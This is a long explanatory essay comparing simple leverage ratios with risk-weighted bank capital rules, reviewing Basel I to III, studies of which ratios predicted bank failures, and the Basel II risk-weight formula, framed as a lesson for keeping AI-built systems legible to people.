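# Simple and risk-sensitive bank capital rules, and what they teach about keeping AI-built systems legible

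## How simple and risk-sensitive capital rules work

Bank capital rules set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders. A simple rule sets a minimum ratio that anyone can calculate from a bank's published accounts. A risk-sensitive rule ties the requirement to the riskiness of what the bank owns, and since the late 1990s regulators have let large banks measure much of that riskiness with their own statistical models. Both kinds of rule were in force somewhere when the 2008 crisis struck, so the crisis tested both.

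The result matters outside banking because AI now designs software and other systems faster than people can read them. One possible response is a binding limit on the complexity of AI-built systems (software, hardware, models or sets of rules designed mainly by AI), set low enough that people can still understand them. To judge whether the record of bank regulation supports such a limit, and what drawbacks the limit would have, we first need to know what the bank rules do.

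### A bank's balance sheet and its capital

A bank's balance sheet shows what the bank owns and where the money for it came from. The assets are mostly loans to households and companies, government bonds, other securities and cash. Depositors and lenders supplied most of the money, and the bank owes it back to them. The bank's capital is what remains after subtracting those debts from the assets. It belongs to the owners and comes from shares the bank has sold and profits it has kept.

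A bank's capital absorbs losses before its depositors and other lenders do. A bank with assets of 1,000 and deposits and borrowing of 968 has capital of 32. If loans worth 20 go bad, the assets fall to 980, the bank still owes 968, and capital shrinks to 12, but depositors lose nothing. If loans worth 40 go bad instead, the assets no longer cover the debts, and somebody other than the owners has to bear the last 8.

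*Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, explains that capital is a form of funding, not an asset, although people often speak of it as money that a bank "holds" or "sets aside". The bank has lent out the 32 or bought bonds with it, like the rest of its money. To raise its ratio of capital to assets, the bank must sell shares, keep more of its profits or shrink its assets. Swapping loans for cash does not change the amount of capital.

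Without regulation, large banks tend to run with very little capital. Herring (2018), in *The Evolving Complexity of Capital Regulation*, gives two reasons. Most tax codes let companies deduct interest but not dividends, which makes debt cheaper than capital. And creditors of the biggest banks expect a government rescue, so they do not charge enough interest to cover the added risk when a bank borrows more. Meanwhile, much of the damage from a failure falls on people and businesses in the wider economy, who have no say in the bank's funding. Until 1981, American regulators compared each bank's capital with that of its peers. But capital levels fell across the peer groups, so the comparison was no longer much use, and the regulators set numerical minimums instead.

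### Two ratios, two banks

The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, with every asset counted equally. The risk-weighted ratio has the same numerator, but its denominator multiplies each asset by a risk weight, the percentage at which that asset counts:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ (sum of all assets)

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ (sum of each asset × its risk weight)

Two invented banks show the difference. Their risk weights come from the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the first worldwide agreement on bank capital, which also set a minimum risk-weighted capital ratio of 8%.

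| | Risk weight | Bank A: amount | Bank A: weighted | Bank B: amount | Bank B: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 50% | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Company loans | 100% | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Capital | | 32 | | 80 | |
| Leverage ratio | | 3.2% | | 8% | |
| Risk-weighted ratio | | 8% | | 8% | |

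The two banks are equally strong by the risk-weighted ratio, but Bank B is two and a half times as strong by the leverage ratio. Which ratio is right depends on whether the weights are right. Suppose that in a bad year company loans lose some fraction *x* of their value, mortgages lose half as much, and government bonds lose nothing, as the weights imply. Bank A then loses 200*x* on its mortgages and 200*x* on its company loans, 400*x* in all, and its capital of 32 runs out when *x* reaches 8%. Bank B loses 1,000*x*, and its capital of 80 also runs out at 8%, so the banks are equally safe. But suppose mortgages turn out to lose as much as company loans. Bank A now loses 600*x* and fails when *x* reaches 5.3%, while Bank B still survives up to 8%. A risk-weighted ratio therefore depends on a forecast of relative losses, and is only as reliable as that forecast.

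The leverage ratio contains no such forecast, so it doesn't change when a bank swaps safe assets for riskier ones of the same value. If Bank A sells its 400 of government bonds and lends the money to companies, its leverage ratio stays at 3.2%, but its risk-weighted assets double to 800 and its risk-weighted ratio halves to 4%, far below the minimum.

In the opposite case, Bank A borrows another 1,000 and buys government bonds with it. The new bonds have a weight of zero, so its risk-weighted ratio remains 8%. But its leverage ratio drops to 1.6%, and a fall of 2.3% in the value of its bonds would now wipe out the owners' capital. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* justifies keeping a leverage requirement beside the risk-weighted one on roughly the grounds that assigning risk weights always involves errors and uncertainty, and that a measure without weights limits the resulting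 harm.

### From Basel I to Basel III

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s increased the Committee's concern that the big international banks were becoming less well capitalized while their risks rose. Herring recounts that banks in countries that had tightened their rules also complained that Japanese rivals with lower capital requirements were undercutting their prices.

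The Basel Committee chose risk weights over a leverage ratio, which some of its members already used, and gave three reasons. Weights allowed fairer comparison between countries whose banks held different kinds of assets. They made it easier to include promises and guarantees that do not appear on the balance sheet. And they did not discourage banks from holding safe, easily sold assets, whereas a leverage ratio does, because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. Herring reports that the leverage ratios of the early 1980s did lead many banks to replace safe, low-yielding assets with riskier ones and to move business off the balance sheet.

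Basel I, the 1988 agreement, used five risk weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Mortgages got 50% because losses on them had been very low in most countries. Items off the balance sheet were first multiplied by a conversion factor. A promise to lend a company 100 over the next two years counted as a loan of 50, took the 100% weight, and so needed capital of 4 at the 8% minimum. The Committee described the weights as broad-brush judgements and warned against using them to price loans. It never explained why the minimum should be 8%. Herring suggests that the figure was accepted without much argument because it inconvenienced none of the major banks.

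Basel I mainly covered the risk that borrowers would fail to repay. By the mid-1990s the largest banks were trading large volumes of bonds, currencies and derivatives, and could lose heavily from price movements alone. The Basel Committee first proposed a standardised approach to this risk, in which the regulator set the same charges for all banks. The banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed, on conditions (*Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks*, 1996). For the first time, banks could use their own statistical models, called internal models, to set a capital requirement, with a supervisor's approval.

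Each day the bank's model estimates a "value-at-risk", the loss that the bank has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of exceeding over ten trading days. The model must use at least a year of price history. The capital charge is the higher of yesterday's value-at-risk and three times its average over the last sixty business days. If that average is 10 and yesterday's figure was below 30, the bank needs capital of 30. The bank then multiplies the charge by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, and adds the resulting 375 to the risk-weighted assets for its loans. Many banks objected to the multiplier of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee replied that prices make extreme moves more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, and that the past is not always a good guide to the future.

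The bluntness of Basel I created pressure to extend models to ordinary lending. A loan to almost any private company had a weight of 100%, whether the company was financially sound or close to bankruptcy. A bank that wanted more risk and more income could move its lending from the safest companies to the weakest without needing more capital. It could also reduce its requirement by changing the borrower. In Herring's example, a loan to the government of an emerging economy had a weight of 100%, but a short-term loan to a state-owned bank in the same country had a weight of 20%. Such moves are called arbitrage, which means rearranging activities so that the measured requirement falls while the real risk does not. Banks could also do this by packaging loans into securities. In its June 1999 proposal for a new accord, which the Reserve Bank of India republished as *A New Capital Adequacy Framework*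 (2000), the Basel Committee conceded that the existing weights gave at best a crude measure of risk, and called arbitrage an increasing problem.

The remedy was Basel II, agreed in 2004. It rested on the reasonable argument that arbitrage depends on a gap between the regulator's measure of risk and the bank's own, so a regulator who adopts the bank's measure closes the gap. Banks with approved systems would estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula written by the Basel Committee would turn the estimate into a risk weight. Other banks would use a standardised approach with more categories than before, many of them tied to credit rating agencies' grades. The stated aim in the Committee's *Basel II* (2004) was to keep total capital in the system about the same while giving banks an incentive, in practice a lower capital requirement, to move to the more advanced methods.

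In the financial crisis, many banks turned out to have too little capital, and some of what had counted as capital could not absorb losses. Basel III, agreed in 2010, raised the minimum capital requirement, narrowed the definition of capital and introduced requirements for cash and other liquid assets. It also added an international leverage ratio as a backstop. It kept the internal models, but later reforms limited them with an output floor, which prevents model-based risk-weighted assets from falling below a set share of the standardised figure.

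### Pages and parameters

The best-known tally of this growth comes from Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials. They put Basel I at 30 pages, Basel II at 347 and Basel III at 616. The figures are sound, but they show the total size of the rulebook at each date, not the length of each new agreement. The Basel II agreement of 2004 ran to 251 pages. The 347 pages are those of the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006), a compilation that also includes the trading rules of 1996 and the surviving parts of Basel I. The 616 pages combine Basel II, Basel III and a package issued between them, and they include the rules on liquid assets, which are not capital rules. National law adds further pages. American regulators turned Basel I into 18 pages and British ones into 13, and by the time of Basel III the domestic documents exceeded 1,000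 pages in both countries.

The larger change happened inside the banks, and page counts don't measure it. Basel I used a handful of numbers, all printed in the agreement. Haldane and Madouros estimated how many parameters, or quantities estimated from data or set by judgement, a large international bank using models would need. Mortgages took about 40 models with 400 to 600 parameters in total, and lending to large companies and institutions took about 100 models with 500 to 1,500. The total for their five loan portfolios was between 1,000 and 2,300. Turning the models' estimates into a capital requirement takes more parameters, and they guessed that the whole loan book would need thousands or tens of thousands.

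The trading side has far more parameters because a value-at-risk model has to represent how each price moves with every other. With *n* risk factors, it needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 variances and covariances, so a model with 3,000 factors needs about 4.5 million. Haldane and Madouros put the total for a large bank at several million. They added that a typical market-risk model is estimated from less than five years of data, and a typical credit model from 20 to 30 years, which covers barely one cycle of boom and crisis.

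Another widely cited set of figures counts risk categories and calculations rather than parameters. In the speech *Capital Discipline*, Haldane (2011) estimated that a large bank's risk categories had risen from about seven under Basel I to over 200,000 under Basel II, and the calculations behind its capital ratio from single figures to over 200 million. A year later, Haldane and Madouros cited the same speech for "several million" calculations, which suggests how rough these numbers are. The number of calculations is also a poor measure of complexity, because a bank that applies one formula to a million mortgages performs a million calculations without adding any parameters. The parameter estimates are a better guide, as orders of magnitude, and they show an increase from fewer than ten to several million in about twenty years.

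The Basel Committee's *The regulatory framework* (2013), a discussion paper on whether the rules had become too complex, distinguishes two meanings of "risk-sensitive". A rule is risk-sensitive in advance if it draws fine distinctions between loans, and risk-sensitive in hindsight if it distinguished sound banks from those that later failed. Having millions of parameters guarantees the first kind of sensitivity but not the second, which can be judged only from a record of bank failures.

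### What "simple" means

The word "simple" is also ambiguous. In arguments about capital, it can mean that a rule has few parameters, that its rulebook is short, or that outsiders can recompute its result. The leverage ratio comes close to having all three properties, and Basel I was not far off. Haldane described Basel I's ratio as a sum that a competent clerk could do on the back of a small envelope. Perhaps people conflate the properties because they occur together in these rules, but each has a different benefit. Having few parameters limits the errors that arise when a model is fitted to a short history. A director, a legislator or a newly hired supervisor can read all of a short rulebook. When outsiders can recompute the result, an investor or auditor can catch a mistake or manipulation without taking the bank's word.

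The 1996 rule is simple by page count but has none of the other virtues of a simple rule. Its capital charge can be stated in three or four sentences: the bank uses a year of data to estimate a ten-day loss that it has a 99% chance of not exceeding, then multiplies that by three. But the calculation depends on millions of parameters that the bank estimates and nobody outside it can see.

A result can also be easy to recompute when the rule is long and has many parameters. Suppose a regulator published 10,000 risk weights, one for each combination of borrower, country, collateral and maturity. The document would be unreadable, but anyone with a laptop and a list of the bank's assets could reproduce its capital ratio exactly, because the regulator had fixed and published every weight. Any standardised approach shares this property to some degree, however long it grows.

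A capital rule can have few parameters and still need a long rulebook. Basel I had five risk weights, and the annex that assigns assets to them fills two pages, but the definition of capital, the numerator, takes about nine. That definition was also the hardest part to negotiate. The Germans wanted to count only owners' equity, while the French, whose large banks were state-owned, wanted to count generous amounts of long-term debt. A leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets, has no risk weights but needs the same long definition of capital.

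The leverage ratio also depends on accounting. An outsider can check the division but must accept the bank's valuation of its own loans. During the crisis, Citigroup reported a risk-weighted ratio of 11.8%, comfortably above the minimum, when its stock market value was about 1% of the book value of its assets. Understated risk weights explain some of that contrast, as Herring notes, and overstated asset values explain some too. The leverage ratio removes the risk weights but does not correct overstated asset values.

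Simple rules can also add up to a complex system. Herring counted thirty-nine separate capital requirements for the largest American banks, many of which would look simple on their own. They are built from five definitions of capital and five denominators, and Herring judged that three-quarters of the requirements could be removed with no loss of rigour.

Legibility is a further property, and the one that matters for AI-built systems. A system is legible if a competent person can, in a reasonable time, explain what it does, predict its behaviour in a new case and change it safely. The closest idea in the banking literature is the Basel Committee's test for a simple standard, that people can understand it "with reasonable effort". None of the three kinds of simplicity is the same as legibility. A supervisor with a bank's code and data could confirm the arithmetic by reproducing the capital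 requirement exactly, and still not know why mortgages in one region need twice the capital of those in another, or what the model will do when house prices fall.

The leverage ratio easily passes the tests of explanation and prediction, as the case of Bank A showed, but changing it safely is harder than it looks. Anyone can calculate how much more capital a bank would need if the minimum rose from 3% to 4%. Even when a rule is perfectly legible, though, it can be hard to predict how banks will change their assets in response. In the early 1980s, many banks reacted to a simple ratio by buying riskier assets.

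## Which ratios predicted the bank failures of 2008

Researchers can test how well a capital ratio measures a bank's strength by checking whether banks that failed had lower ratios beforehand than banks that survived. In the 2008 crisis, the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio among the world's largest banks, but the risk-weighted ratio did better among small American banks. Evidence from an earlier wave of American bank failures also gave some support to risk weights.

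### American failures around 1990

In *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000) used 628 American bank failures from between 1989 and 1993 to compare the leverage ratio with a risk-weighted ratio based on Basel I's weights. Both ratios had the same numerator, Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits.

Over one year, the two ratios predicted failure almost equally well. The tenth of banks with the lowest leverage ratios included 600 of the 628 banks that failed within a year, and the tenth with the lowest risk-weighted ratios included 596. The failure rate fell steeply as capital rose. Of the banks with zero or negative capital, 82% failed within a year, compared with 4.7% of those with a leverage ratio between 4 and 5% and 0.3% of those between 6 and 7%.

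These figures are less impressive than they look, because a bank that has lost its capital has in effect already failed. A 1991 American law also required supervisors to close banks whose capital fell below a set level, so a low ratio could cause the failure it predicted.

A useful warning has to come earlier, and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failures better over longer periods. Of the banks that failed in the second year after the measurement, 83% were in the weakest tenth by risk-weighted ratio and 78% in the weakest tenth by leverage ratio. Estrella and colleagues also used ratios from early 1988 to predict failures up to the end of 1993. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, the risk-weighted ratio scored 0.047 and the leverage ratio 0.032, so neither explained much. The researchers suggest that differences in risk take time to show. A risky loan may be very likely to default within three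 years but unlikely to default within a month.

Both ratios can also give a late warning because banks have some control over when they report losses. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied New England banks that failed between 1988 and 1994. According to American Banker's *Capital Ratios Fail to Provide Early Warning, Boston Fed Says*, they found that troubled banks often reported poor ratios only after supervisors had examined them. Changing the ratio's denominator doesn't fix this, because the late losses distort the numerator.

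Estrella and colleagues concluded that regulators could use the leverage ratio as a backstop because it takes almost no effort to calculate. They did not propose it as a replacement for more sophisticated measures.

### The largest banks in 2006

Haldane and Madouros made a stronger case for the leverage ratio. They studied about 100 banks with assets of more than $100 billion at the end of 2006, and counted a bank as failed if the authorities had to wind it up, restructure it or rescue it during the crisis. By that definition, 37 banks failed. Their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1% level. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

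Haldane and Madouros then ran logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of failure change with each ratio. The coefficient on the leverage ratio was −0.37, with a standard error of 0.13, so each extra percentage point was associated with about 31% lower odds of failure. The coefficient on the risk-weighted ratio was −0.16, or about 15% lower odds per point. Its standard error was 0.11, so this result could easily have arisen by chance.

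The gap between the two effects is smaller than it looks from these numbers. Large banks' risk-weighted assets were roughly half of their total assets, so a point on the risk-weighted ratio represents about half as much capital as a point on the leverage ratio. The regression that included both ratios is better evidence. The leverage coefficient barely moved, to −0.35, while the risk-weighted coefficient shrank to −0.07, so the risk-weighted ratio added almost no information beyond the leverage ratio.

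Among the 45 banks with enough data for a comparison with stock market values, market value divided by total assets explained about ten times as much of the variation in failures as the regulatory risk-weighted ratio did. This is weak evidence for simple rules because, although the measure is simple to calculate, a share price already reflects many investors' judgements about a bank's prospects.

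In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), Aikman, Galesic and colleagues extended the work to 116 large banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed. For each of eleven indicators, they looked for the threshold that best separated failures from survivors. The best threshold for the leverage ratio was 4.15%. About 74% of the failed banks and 35% of the survivors were below it. The researchers scored each indicator by subtracting the share of failures it caught from the share of survivors it wrongly flagged and halving the result, so a perfect indicator scores −0.5 and a useless one scores 0. The leverage ratio scored −0.20, the best of the capital measures, and the risk-weighted ratio scored −0.11. The amount a bank had borrowed from financial markets and institutions, a simple measure of unstable funding, also scored −0.20.

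This is only a partial replication, because Haldane and Madouros had drawn on early results from the same research, and both analyses cover the same crisis and many of the same banks. The roughly 40 failures also provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would, because banks in the same country shared a housing market and a government. Government decisions partly determined which banks counted as failed, so Aikman and colleagues reclassified several. For example, they treated UniCredit as a survivor because it had considered state aid but not taken it. The leverage ratio was still the better predictor with the banks reclassified.

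A more serious problem is that the leverage ratio outperformed a simple risk-weighted rule, while Haldane and Madouros presented the result as evidence against detailed, model-based risk weights. Aikman and colleagues point out that the risk-weighted ratios for 2006 were still Basel I ratios, with only a few categories of risk. Banks' internal models played no part in them, except for trading assets that came under the 1996 rules. The comparison therefore shows that a rule with no weights predicted failure better than a rule with a handful of weights, but not how a rule with thousands of estimated parameters would have done.

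Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2013), in *Bank Capital*, avoided having to define failure by looking at share prices. They studied banks in several countries and found that differences in capital had little effect on stock returns before the crisis. During the crisis, the shares of better-capitalized banks did better, and the link was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-weighted ratio. In slides for a talk on the study, also titled *Bank Capital*, they concluded more bluntly that the risk adjustment of assets "was not believable, especially for large banks". But share prices reflect what investors believed. If investors had stopped trusting risk weights and were judging banks by their leverage, the leverage ratio would track returns whether or not it was the better measure of risk.

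### Small American banks

Haldane and Madouros repeated their test on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small and regional. Of the full sample, 442 had failed since 2007. This time the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure at the 1% significance level, while the leverage ratio was not significant even at the 10% level.

The regression with both ratios gave an odd result. The coefficient on the risk-weighted ratio was −0.22, as one would expect, but the coefficient on the leverage ratio was +0.27. Taken literally, more capital per dollar of assets went with more failures. The explanation lies in the arithmetic of the two ratios:

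leverage ratio ÷ risk-weighted ratio = risk-weighted assets ÷ total assets = average risk weight

If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must have the riskier assets. Suppose both have a risk-weighted ratio of 10%, but their average risk weights are 50% and 100%. Their leverage ratios are then 5% and 10%. The estimated coefficients imply that the bank with the riskier assets has nearly four times the odds of failure, although Basel I treats the two as equally strong. So Basel I's weights identified the riskier small banks and, if anything, understated the difference.

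Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. American banks were already subject to a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, and the risk-weighted ratio would reflect the added risk. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for small banks, whose business is easier to model.

*Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) provides a way to test the explanation based on regulation, because every bank in its sample was subject to the American leverage ratio. Yang followed 7,686 commercial banks from 2008 to 2012, during which 417 failed, and measured each bank's ratios a year before the outcome. The regressions also allowed for bad loans, earnings, funding, local house prices and the condition of the parent company. Yang criticized earlier American studies for pooling all banks, and split the sample into the largest tenth and the rest.

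Among the largest tenth of banks, an extra percentage point on the leverage ratio reduced a typical failing bank's probability of failure by about 3.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for the risk-weighted ratio. Adding the leverage ratio to a model that already contained the risk-weighted ratio improved the fit significantly (p = 0.0015), but adding the risk-weighted ratio to a model that contained the leverage ratio did not (p = 0.90). Among the smaller banks, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor, and the leverage ratio added nothing to a model that included it.

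Both groups faced the same kind of leverage requirement, so regulation alone can't explain why they differed. Yang's result suggests that size or complexity matters, but Aikman and colleagues found evidence that regulation may matter too. In their sample of very large banks, the leverage ratio predicted failure less well for the American ones, which were complex and also subject to a leverage rule.

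Internal models can hardly explain why risk-weighted ratios did badly for larger banks in this sample, although Yang suggests that explanation because such banks could use the models to hide their risks. In the American rules Yang describes, internal models are generally for banks with assets above $250 billion, and the 417 failed banks had only $236 billion combined. Yang also counted a bank as failed only if it closed. Hardly any of the 100 largest banks closed, because the government rescued them, so the "large" failures in this study were mostly medium-sized banks. Predictions based on the two ratios also differed only slightly in how accurately they separated failed banks from survivors.

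### Why a simple rule can predict better

It seems strange that a ratio which ignores risk could ever predict failure better than one that measures it. Statistics offers an explanation. The expected error of a prediction has three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same model to many different samples of data, bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and variance is how widely its predictions scatter from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. A simple model tends to have high bias because it leaves things out. A complex model has lower bias but more parameters to estimate, and when data are scarce it fits the accidents of its sample. This overfitting raises the variance.

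An invented example shows how bias and variance can trade off. Suppose one kind of loan loses 2% a year on average and another loses 4%. Losses on each are small in most years and very large in a few, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A regulator ignores the difference and assumes 3% for both. That figure is off by one point for each kind of loan, a squared error of 1, but it has no variance because it doesn't depend on data. A bank instead estimates each average from *n* years of data. Its estimates have no bias, but their variance is 25/*n*. With five years of data, the bank's expected squared error is 5, five times the regulator's. The bank needs more than 25 years of data to do better.

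The result depends on the true averages. If they are 1% and 5%, the regulator's assumption has a squared error of 4, and the bank does better after seven years. A crude rule therefore works well when it groups fairly similar things, or when data are scarce relative to how much outcomes vary. Major banking crises are rare, so data on them are always scarce.

### Tests with prices and samples of banks

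Haldane and Madouros support this argument with several tests, some borrowed and some their own. The best known of the borrowed tests is from DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, who compared ways of dividing money among investments, including an equal split and the textbook method. The textbook method estimates each investment's average return and how the returns move together, then calculates the best mix. With 25 investments, it needed more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than the equal split.

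Like the equal split, the leverage ratio gives every asset the same weight. But an investor has to estimate average returns, which is very hard to do from short histories, while a regulator only needs to know which assets can lose more. Sometimes this is obvious. Aikman and colleagues give the example of two mortgages, one for 95% of the house's value and the other for 25%.

In their own experiment, Haldane and Madouros generated artificial daily prices from a known formula, in which each day's volatility depends on the volatility and price movements of the previous three days. They then forecast volatility with models of varying complexity, including the correct one. The correct model has seven parameters and the simplest has three. With less than about two years of data, the simplest model forecast better than the correct one. The correct model did better only with more than 100,000 trading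 days of data, or about 400 years, and the simplest model became materially worse only at about 1,000 years.

The experiment behind the often-cited figure of 400 years is a good argument for measuring risk with three parameters instead of seven, but it doesn't show that a rule can leave out risk, as the leverage ratio does. The simple model was itself a risk model, which updated its estimate of volatility every day. It must also have been very nearly correct if it was hardly any worse than the complex model even after centuries of data. But real markets change their behaviour over time, so the long and stable history that a complex model needs may never exist.

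Tests on real prices gave similar results. Haldane and Madouros used monthly prices of silver, wheat and hogs going back to 1890 to forecast how often losses between 1970 and 2010 would exceed a set level. With 20 to 30 years of data, simple averages of past volatility did much better than a complex model, and with 75 years they did at least as well. In a test on about 200 American shares, the two approaches did about equally well for portfolios of two or three shares, and the simple one's advantage grew as the portfolio got larger. This test is the closest to a bank's trading book, which involves thousands of prices.

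Haldane and Madouros also fitted a model with five standard indicators of a bank's health (capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity) to random samples of the small American banks, and used it to predict failures among some 4,300 others. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than every model with a single indicator, and worse even than assigning every bank the same probability of failure. With 1,000 banks, it did better than assigning equal probabilities, but still worse than a model that used only liquidity.

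The result for 100 banks is unsurprising, because about 5% of the banks failed and a typical sample therefore contained five failures from which to estimate the effects of five indicators. The result for 1,000 banks is more surprising, because those samples contained about fifty failures. But the liquidity model was the best of several single-indicator models, and nobody could have been sure in 2006 that it would be.

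I don't think the experiment helps explain, as it was meant to, why the risk-weighted ratio did better among small banks. A capital ratio with fixed weights can't overfit a sample of failures, because it isn't estimated from one.

### Fat tails and short decision trees

Aikman and colleagues tested internal models more directly by simulating the capital requirements for a large British bank's loans to companies. They created long artificial histories by shuffling ten-year blocks of corporate bond default rates from 1920 to 2011. Basel I required capital of 8 for every 100 lent, while Basel II's standardised approach required between 1.60 and 12, depending on the borrower's credit rating. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimated default probabilities from the previous five years and put them into Basel II's formula.

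The formula is meant to set capital high enough that losses exceed it only once in 1,000 years. In the simulation, losses exceeded the model-based requirement about once in 100 years and never exceeded the other two requirements. The model-based approach also required about a third less capital, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The standardised approach still did better after its weights were scaled down to make average capital the same.

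The cause is that defaults have "fat tails", meaning that long calm periods end in sudden clusters of defaults far more often than a bell curve would imply. After five calm years, the last bad year drops out of the bank's data. This lowers the estimated risk and therefore the capital requirement, so the bank is short of capital when the next cluster comes. With 20 years of data, the model-based approach roughly met its target. In a separate test that made the tails fatter but kept the average and variance of losses constant, the models tended to do worse.

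The ranking reversed for the lowest-rated loans. Losses exceeded capital in about 6% of years under the model-based approach, 19% under the standardised approach and 30% under Basel I. Defaults on these loans are common, so even five years of data contain plenty of them, and a fixed requirement of 8 is far too low. The simulation put the models at a disadvantage by using only five years of data, the shortest history that Basel II allows, but it also favoured them by assuming that banks never choose their estimates to reduce the requirement.

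Aikman and colleagues also tried combining a few indicators in a short decision tree, of the kind some doctors use to decide which patients need intensive care. Their tree for banks asks up to four questions:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, raise a red flag.
2. Is the bank's stock market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, raise a red flag.
3. Is its borrowing from markets and institutions below $177 billion? If so, give it a green flag.
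4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, raise a red flag, and otherwise a green one.

UBS, which needed a rescue by the Swiss authorities, had a leverage ratio of 1.7% and gets a red flag at the first question. Wachovia, an American bank that also failed, passes the first two questions and gets a green flag at the last. None of the four indicators measures its large holdings of subprime mortgages, which contributed to its failure.

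The tree caught 82% of the failures but also flagged half of the survivors. If missed failures and false alarms matter equally, the leverage ratio alone did slightly better. On banks left out of the fitting, trees built by an algorithm did about as well as logistic regressions on the same indicators, and which method came out ahead depended on the indicators included. The main argument for the tree is therefore that people can follow it. A supervisor can tell a bank's directors which answer led to the red flag.

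### When a measure becomes a target

A measure that predicts well while nobody is trying to influence it may stop predicting well once a regulator sets a minimum for it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and Haldane and Madouros acknowledge it as the case against relying on a leverage ratio.

Suppose no leverage rule exists, and cautious bankers choose both more capital and safer loans. A high leverage ratio then predicts survival well, because it is a sign of caution as well as a cushion against losses. Now suppose a regulator sets a minimum of 4%. The least cautious bankers raise their capital to 4% and buy riskier assets to restore their profits. Their ratios now look like those of more cautious banks, so the ratio predicts survival less well. The rule may still provide some protection, because these banks have more capital than before.

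Goodhart's law also complicates the comparison between the ratios, because regulators had made different ones into targets at different times.

| Study | Banks | Minimum ratios in force | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estrella and colleagues | American banks, ratios from early 1988 | Leverage | Risk-weighted |
| Haldane and Madouros | Largest banks worldwide, 2006 | Risk-weighted; also leverage in the US | Leverage |
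| Haldane and Madouros | Mostly small American banks, 2006 | Both | Risk-weighted |
| Yang | Largest tenth of American banks, 2008–2012 | Both | Leverage |

In early 1988 American banks had to meet a leverage ratio, and the Basel I weights were not yet in force. In 2006 most large banks outside the United States had to meet a risk-weighted ratio but no leverage ratio. In both cases, the ratio that most of the banks weren't targeting predicted failure better. The leverage ratio may therefore have predicted well in 2008 as much because most countries didn't regulate it as because it is simple. Where banks were already targeting both ratios, the results differ by size of bank, which Goodhart's law doesn't explain. Four comparisons are too few to separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of regulation.

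A ratio that predicts bank failures also won't necessarily prevent them when regulators set a minimum for it. The median failed bank in Aikman and colleagues' sample had a leverage ratio of 3.46%, so more than half of the failed banks would have met Basel III's 3% minimum on their reported 2006 figures. Haldane and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7% to guard against failure in this crisis. The median survivor had a ratio of 4.69%, so a 7% minimum would have forced most survivors to raise capital or shrink too. We can't tell from the 2006 ratios which assets the banks would have bought under such a rule.

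## How banks used internal models to lower their requirements

Banks began to use internal models for ordinary loans only when Basel II took effect, so the 2006 ratios can't be used to test those models. Later studies of loans made under the new rules compared each bank's estimate of risk with actual defaults, or with other banks' estimates for the same borrower. They found that banks tended to report lower risk when doing so saved them capital. It is harder to establish how much of this was deliberate.

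### From an estimate to a risk weight

Once a supervisor has approved a bank's model for company loans, the bank uses it to estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes a typical model as a regression of past defaults on figures from companies' accounts, such as debt, profits and cash flow. The model can also include qualitative information, such as how good a company's managers are. Loan officers can overrule the result, but the supervisor may ask for a new model if they do so too often.

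In the "foundation" version of the approach, the bank estimates only the default probability. The regulator sets the other numbers, including the loss given default, which is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. In the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates the loss given default and the amount the borrower will owe at the time of default.

A fixed formula then turns the estimates into a risk weight. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning. To meet the target of one shortfall in a thousand years, the formula first works out how likely the borrower would be to default in a year that bad:

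p* = N[(G(p) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

risk weight = 12.5 × L × (p* − p) × m

Here *p* is the bank's estimate of the default probability in an average year, *p** is the probability in the very bad year, and *L* is the loss given default. N is the cumulative normal distribution (the bell curve), and G is its inverse. The formula assumes that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold, which is G(*p*). *R* measures how closely companies' assets follow the wider economy. For large companies it is very nearly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50*p*), so it falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest.

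The formula subtracts *p* because interest income and provisions are supposed to cover average losses, leaving capital to cover the rest. The factor *m* adjusts for the loan's maturity, *M* years, since a company has more time to deteriorate during a long loan:

m = [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln p)²

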